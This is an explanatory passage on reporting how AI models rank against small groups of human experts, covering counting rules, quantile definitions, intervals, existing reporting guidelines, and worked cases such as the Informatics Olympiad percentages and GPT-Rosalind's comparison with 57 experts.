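An evaluator who ranks a model among a small group of people can fit everything a reader needs into a short paragraph. It should give:

- who the people were, how the evaluator recruited them, and why the evaluator left anyone out
- n for this particular test, since some participants may have skipped it
- how many people scored below the model, the same as the model and above it (the three numbers should add up to n)
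- the counting rule, or the software function and its settings, and whether the list included the model's own score
- which model score the evaluator ranked: a single run, an average or the best of several
- a confidence interval and the method behind it
- the individual scores, if the participants' privacy allows.

For the invented twelve-expert example, the central part could read:

> In a single run, the model scored 36 percent, higher than 10 of the 12 experts and lower than the other 2, with no ties. It therefore beat 83 percent of this group (below rule, model not counted in the group). For experts in general, the 95 percent Wilson interval for this share is 55 to 95 percent.

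The twelve scores can follow on one line. The three counts (10, 0 and 2) are the most useful part, because a reader can use them to calculate a percentile rank under any rule that only counts people. A reader given only "83rd percentile" can't recover the counts without knowing n.

For an expert threshold, the evaluator should name the quantile definition and publish the scores on either side of the threshold. Three scores are enough for the 80th percentile of the twelve experts. The nine standard definitions use positions between 9.6 and 10.4, so a reader who knows the ninth, tenth and eleventh scores from the bottom (30, 34 and 41) can recalculate the threshold under all nine. It also helps to state what kind of number the threshold is, since OpenAI's 54 percent was first a consensus baseline and then an 80th percentile.

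Specialists in a small field may recognise each other from a list of job titles. Publishing the scores in order, separately from the participants' qualifications, removes most of that risk. If details are too sensitive to publish, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and printing that party's statement in the report. The suggestion concerns hazardous information, but the same arrangement would work for individual scores.

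### Counts or percentiles

When the human group has fewer than about 100 people, a report should lead with the count, because one person or a change of convention can move the percentile by a point or more. A count such as "beat 10 of 12 experts" avoids this problem and shows how small the group is.

It also makes clear that the figure describes twelve particular people. Timmerman, De Bildt and Urban (2025), in *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines for reporting psychological test scores, object to the word "group" because writers use it for both a population and a sample. "The 83rd percentile of experts" is ambiguous in the same way, since "experts" could mean all experts or only the twelve in the sample.

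Percentages make results easier to compare. Few readers can see immediately that 10 of 12 (83.3 percent) is better than 29 of 36 (80.6 percent). Evaluators also need percentages to average results over many tests or to check a result against a percentile threshold they committed to beforehand. Even if they report counts, they still have to decide whom to include in the human group. The simplest solution is to give both, with the count first.

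For a large group, the percentage can be reported alone if the wording is clear. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compares AI models with 555 people and labels the results "% of humans outperformed". Every model beat at least 96 percent of them. Each person accounts for less than 0.2 percentage points, and readers can see from the label what the researchers counted, which they couldn't from "percentile". Because participants had judged different subsets of the scenarios, the researchers also compared each person with each model on identical scenarios and found the same pattern.

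### What existing guidance covers

*Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations* (Wei et al., 2025) is about comparisons between AI systems and people. McCaslin and colleagues cite it for several common faults in published baselines. Some reports describe a model as "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were. Many human groups are too small to give a stable baseline, and evaluators sometimes shorten the test for people to save money, which makes the results harder to compare. Ideally, evaluators would calculate in advance how many participants they need.

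Many reports leave out even basic details. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 have a human baseline, and 47 give it as a number. Only one states a time limit for participants, and only one gives the screen resolution. The audit recorded 14 details for each report, including the number of participants and how the researchers recruited them, but not the counting rule.

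STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers reports on tests of chemical and biological capabilities. For a human baseline, its minimum level requires the number of participants, their qualifications, a summary of their scores, the time they had and the resources they could use. Full credit also requires the recruitment method, a measure of uncertainty, the reason for choosing the summary statistic, and how the evaluator motivated participants to do well. All of this must appear in the model report itself, even if another organisation tested the participants.

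None of the human-baseline criteria requires a counting rule or a quantile definition. A developer could report an 80th-percentile threshold with an interval around it and get full credit without saying which of the nine quantile definitions produced the threshold.

The standard's sample texts have the same gap. They describe an invented model that averages 47.3 percent and fifteen invented experts who average 62 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 51.7 to 72.3. If the model and the experts took the same test, a reader can calculate a standard deviation of about 18.6 points from the interval and, assuming normally distributed scores, place the model at roughly the 21st percentile. But the reader cannot tell whether the model beat two of the fifteen experts or five.

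Developers' reports still fall short even on what STREAM does cover. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' spring 2025 reports with the standard and finds noticeable differences. It suggests that developers could easily improve their reports by copying each other's best practices.

The GRoNC comes closer to requiring a counting rule. Timmerman and colleagues developed it with comments from 11 theoretical experts and 14 test developers. For scores that compare a person with a population, it consists of twelve questions, one of which is whether the test's manual describes the type of score and "the procedure to calculate it". A complete answer would include the counting rule, but the guidelines don't recommend one. For a single reference population, they name three formulas as options without choosing between them. For the k-th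 lowest of n people, these are

- Rankit: (k − 1/2) / n
- Blom: (k − 3/8) / (n + 1/4)
- Tukey: (k − 1/3) / (n + 1/3)

The formulas are the inverses of quantile types 5, 9 and 8. They put the tenth-lowest of twelve experts at 79.2, 78.6 and 78.4 percent, so the choice among them matters little.

For important decisions, the guidelines cite a much stricter rule of thumb for group size: at least 400 people per reference population is good, and 300 to 400 is sufficient. With 400 people, the sampling error on a rank of 83 percent is a little under four points either way. The expert groups in AI evaluations are far smaller. However, Timmerman and colleagues accept that a large sample can be impossible to recruit, as with some clinical populations, and that scores from a small sample may then be better than none if the developer warns readers about the uncertainty.

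Their advice on intervals is harder to apply here. The interval they recommend covers error in the individual's own score, and they note that test developers typically ignore sampling error in the norms. Ignoring that error is reasonable when the norms come from hundreds of people, but not when they come from twelve.

Two of their other recommendations are useful for AI tests. Percentiles suit tests with a wide range of scores (more than about 40, as a rule of thumb). If the range is narrower, the developer should either warn readers and correct for the coarse scale, for example by counting half of the tied people, or use broader bands such as tenths. Scores from people also go out of date, after 8 years according to one review system and 20 according to others. For tasks that people do with software, even 8 years seems too long.

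Guidance from public bodies is more general. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments on a draft guide to benchmark testing. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A second NIST announcement, *New Report*, introduces a publication on statistical models and warns that common analyses may rely on implicit assumptions, confuse different notions of performance or misstate uncertainty. An unstated counting rule is an implicit assumption, and reporting a model's best run as its typical performance confuses two notions of performance. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for AI evaluations, lists "expert capability assessment" as a separate category for testing whether a system can do specialised work at a professional level.

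*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, draws on both STREAM and the checklist by Wei and colleagues. Guidance in this field builds on earlier guidance, so one added line on counting rules could spread quickly.

### Inferring an unstated rule

A reader can often work out roughly what an evaluator did from the published percentile and the size of the group.

1. Find n, the number of people whose scores went into this figure.
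2. Multiply the published percentage by n and by n + 1, and look at the whole numbers nearby. List the fractions k/n and k/(n + 1) that round to the published figure. Check half-steps as well, such as 10.5/13, because the midpoint rule produces them.
3. Convert each match into B, the number of people beaten. If there are no ties, k/n means that B = k. The fraction k/(n + 1) means B = k under the below rule but B = k − 1 under the at-or-below rule.
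4. Divide the smallest possible B by n + 1 to get the lowest defensible percentile. Add one to the largest possible B and divide by n + 1 to get the highest.
5. Ask whether the conclusion holds at both ends.

Suppose a report puts a model at the "85th percentile of twelve experts". Neither 10/12 (83.3 percent) nor 11/12 (91.7 percent) rounds to 85, but 11/13 (84.6 percent) does, so the evaluator probably added the model to the group. The model beat eleven experts if the evaluator counted only scores below the model's, and ten if the evaluator counted scores at or below it, including the model's own. Without knowing which rule the evaluator used, a reader can defend any percentile from 10/13 to 12/13, or 77 to 92 percent. That range supports the claim that the model did better than most of the experts, but not that it scored above the 80th percentile.

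If people tied with the model, the upper end must include them too. Functions that interpolate, such as PERCENTRANK.INC, can return values between the fractions, so a match never proves which rule the evaluator used. A figure that matches none of the fractions, such as the 82nd percentile of twelve people, suggests interpolation or a wrong n.

Checking several percentages from the same source can show which formula it used when one percentage is not enough. The International Olympiad in Informatics' *Rain Jiang* page lists one contestant's results over several years, with a percentage beside each placing. The table compares three of those percentages with the values from three possible formulas, where r is the placing.

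| Year | Placing | Published | (n − r + 1) / n | (n − r) / (n − 1) | (n − r) / n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 6 of 330 | 98.48 | 98.48 | 98.48 | 98.18 |
| 2024 | 5 of 353 | 98.87 | 98.87 | 98.86 | 98.58 |
| 2022 | 36 of 349 | 89.97 | 89.97 | 89.94 | 89.68 |

The 2025 result rules out the last formula but fits the other two. The 2024 and 2022 results fit only the first, the at-or-below rule with the contestant included in the group. The International Olympiad in Informatics also publishes the number of contestants, 330 in 2025, so a reader can check n separately.

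OpenAI's system placed sixth at the 2025 olympiad, beating 325 of the 330 human contestants, or 98.48 percent. The human in sixth place beat only 324 but has the same percentage, because the olympiad includes each contestant in the count of people who did no better than they did.

### GPT-Rosalind and 57 experts

The procedure is less conclusive for GPT-Rosalind, a life-science research model that OpenAI released in April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) compares the model with "57 historical scores from human experts in the AI-bio field". The scores come from Dyno Therapeutics, so this is probably the same group of 57 that Anthropic uses. OpenAI reported that "best-of-ten model submissions" ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting how RNA sequences behave and around the 84th at designing new ones, but it did not state a counting rule.

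For the design task, 84 percent of 57 is 47.9 people, and 84 percent of 58 is 48.7. The table gives the percentile rank for each nearby count, assuming no ties.

| Experts beaten | Model outside the group | Pooled, below | Pooled, midpoint | Pooled, at or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 82.46 | 81.03 | 81.90 | 82.76 |
| 48 | 84.21 | 82.76 | 83.62 | 84.48 |
| 49 | 85.96 | 84.48 | 85.34 | 86.21 |

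Four of the twelve entries round to 84, and together they use all four methods, so the rounded figure isn't enough to identify the rule. One decimal place would have helped. A percentile of 84.2 would mean that OpenAI left the model out of the group, and 83.6 would point to the pooled midpoint rule. But 84.5 would fit two rules, because 49/58 could mean that the model beat 49 people under the below rule or 48 under the at-or-below rule.

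The number of experts the model beat is much clearer than the percentile rule used. Its best design beat 48 or 49 of the 57 experts, which gives a defensible range of 48/58 to 50/58, or 82.8 to 86.2 percent. OpenAI wrote "around", so the unrounded figure may have been nearer 83 or 85. That makes 47 a possible count too and lowers the bottom of the range to 81.0 percent. "Better than four in five of these experts" is true for every possible count, but "in the top 15 percent" is not, because a model that beat 48 of them was in the top 15.8 percent.

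Even "better than four in five" is uncertain as a claim about experts in general, because the Wilson interval for 48 of 57 is 73 to 91 percent.

"Above the 95th percentile" on the prediction task has two possible meanings. If OpenAI calculated a percentile rank, the model beat at least 55 of the 57 experts, since 54/57 is only 94.7 percent. If OpenAI compared the model with the experts' 95th-percentile score, some quantile definitions put that score between the 54th- and 55th-lowest, so beating 54 experts could be enough. Under either reading, at most three experts did better, so the model's best attempt was among the top few.

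A bigger problem is that the best of ten attempts doesn't show how good the model's typical attempt is. Suppose each attempt scored like a randomly chosen member of the human group. The best of ten would then rank at the 91st percentile on average, and about one time in five it would beat no more than 48 of the 57 people. The 84th percentile for design could therefore come from a model whose typical attempt is no better than the typical expert's. The typical attempt may be much better than that if the ten scores were close together, but OpenAI did not publish those scores.

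OpenAI's post doesn't describe how Dyno recruited the people or how long they had. Anthropic gives more detail in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, including the human time limit. Dyno graded the models' work with the rubric it had used for "human candidates", which suggests that at least some participants were applying for jobs and had good reason to try hard. If both companies used the same human group, those details also apply to GPT-Rosalind's result. The two companies' results would still be hard to compare, because Anthropic ranked the average of eight attempts and OpenAI ranked the best of ten.
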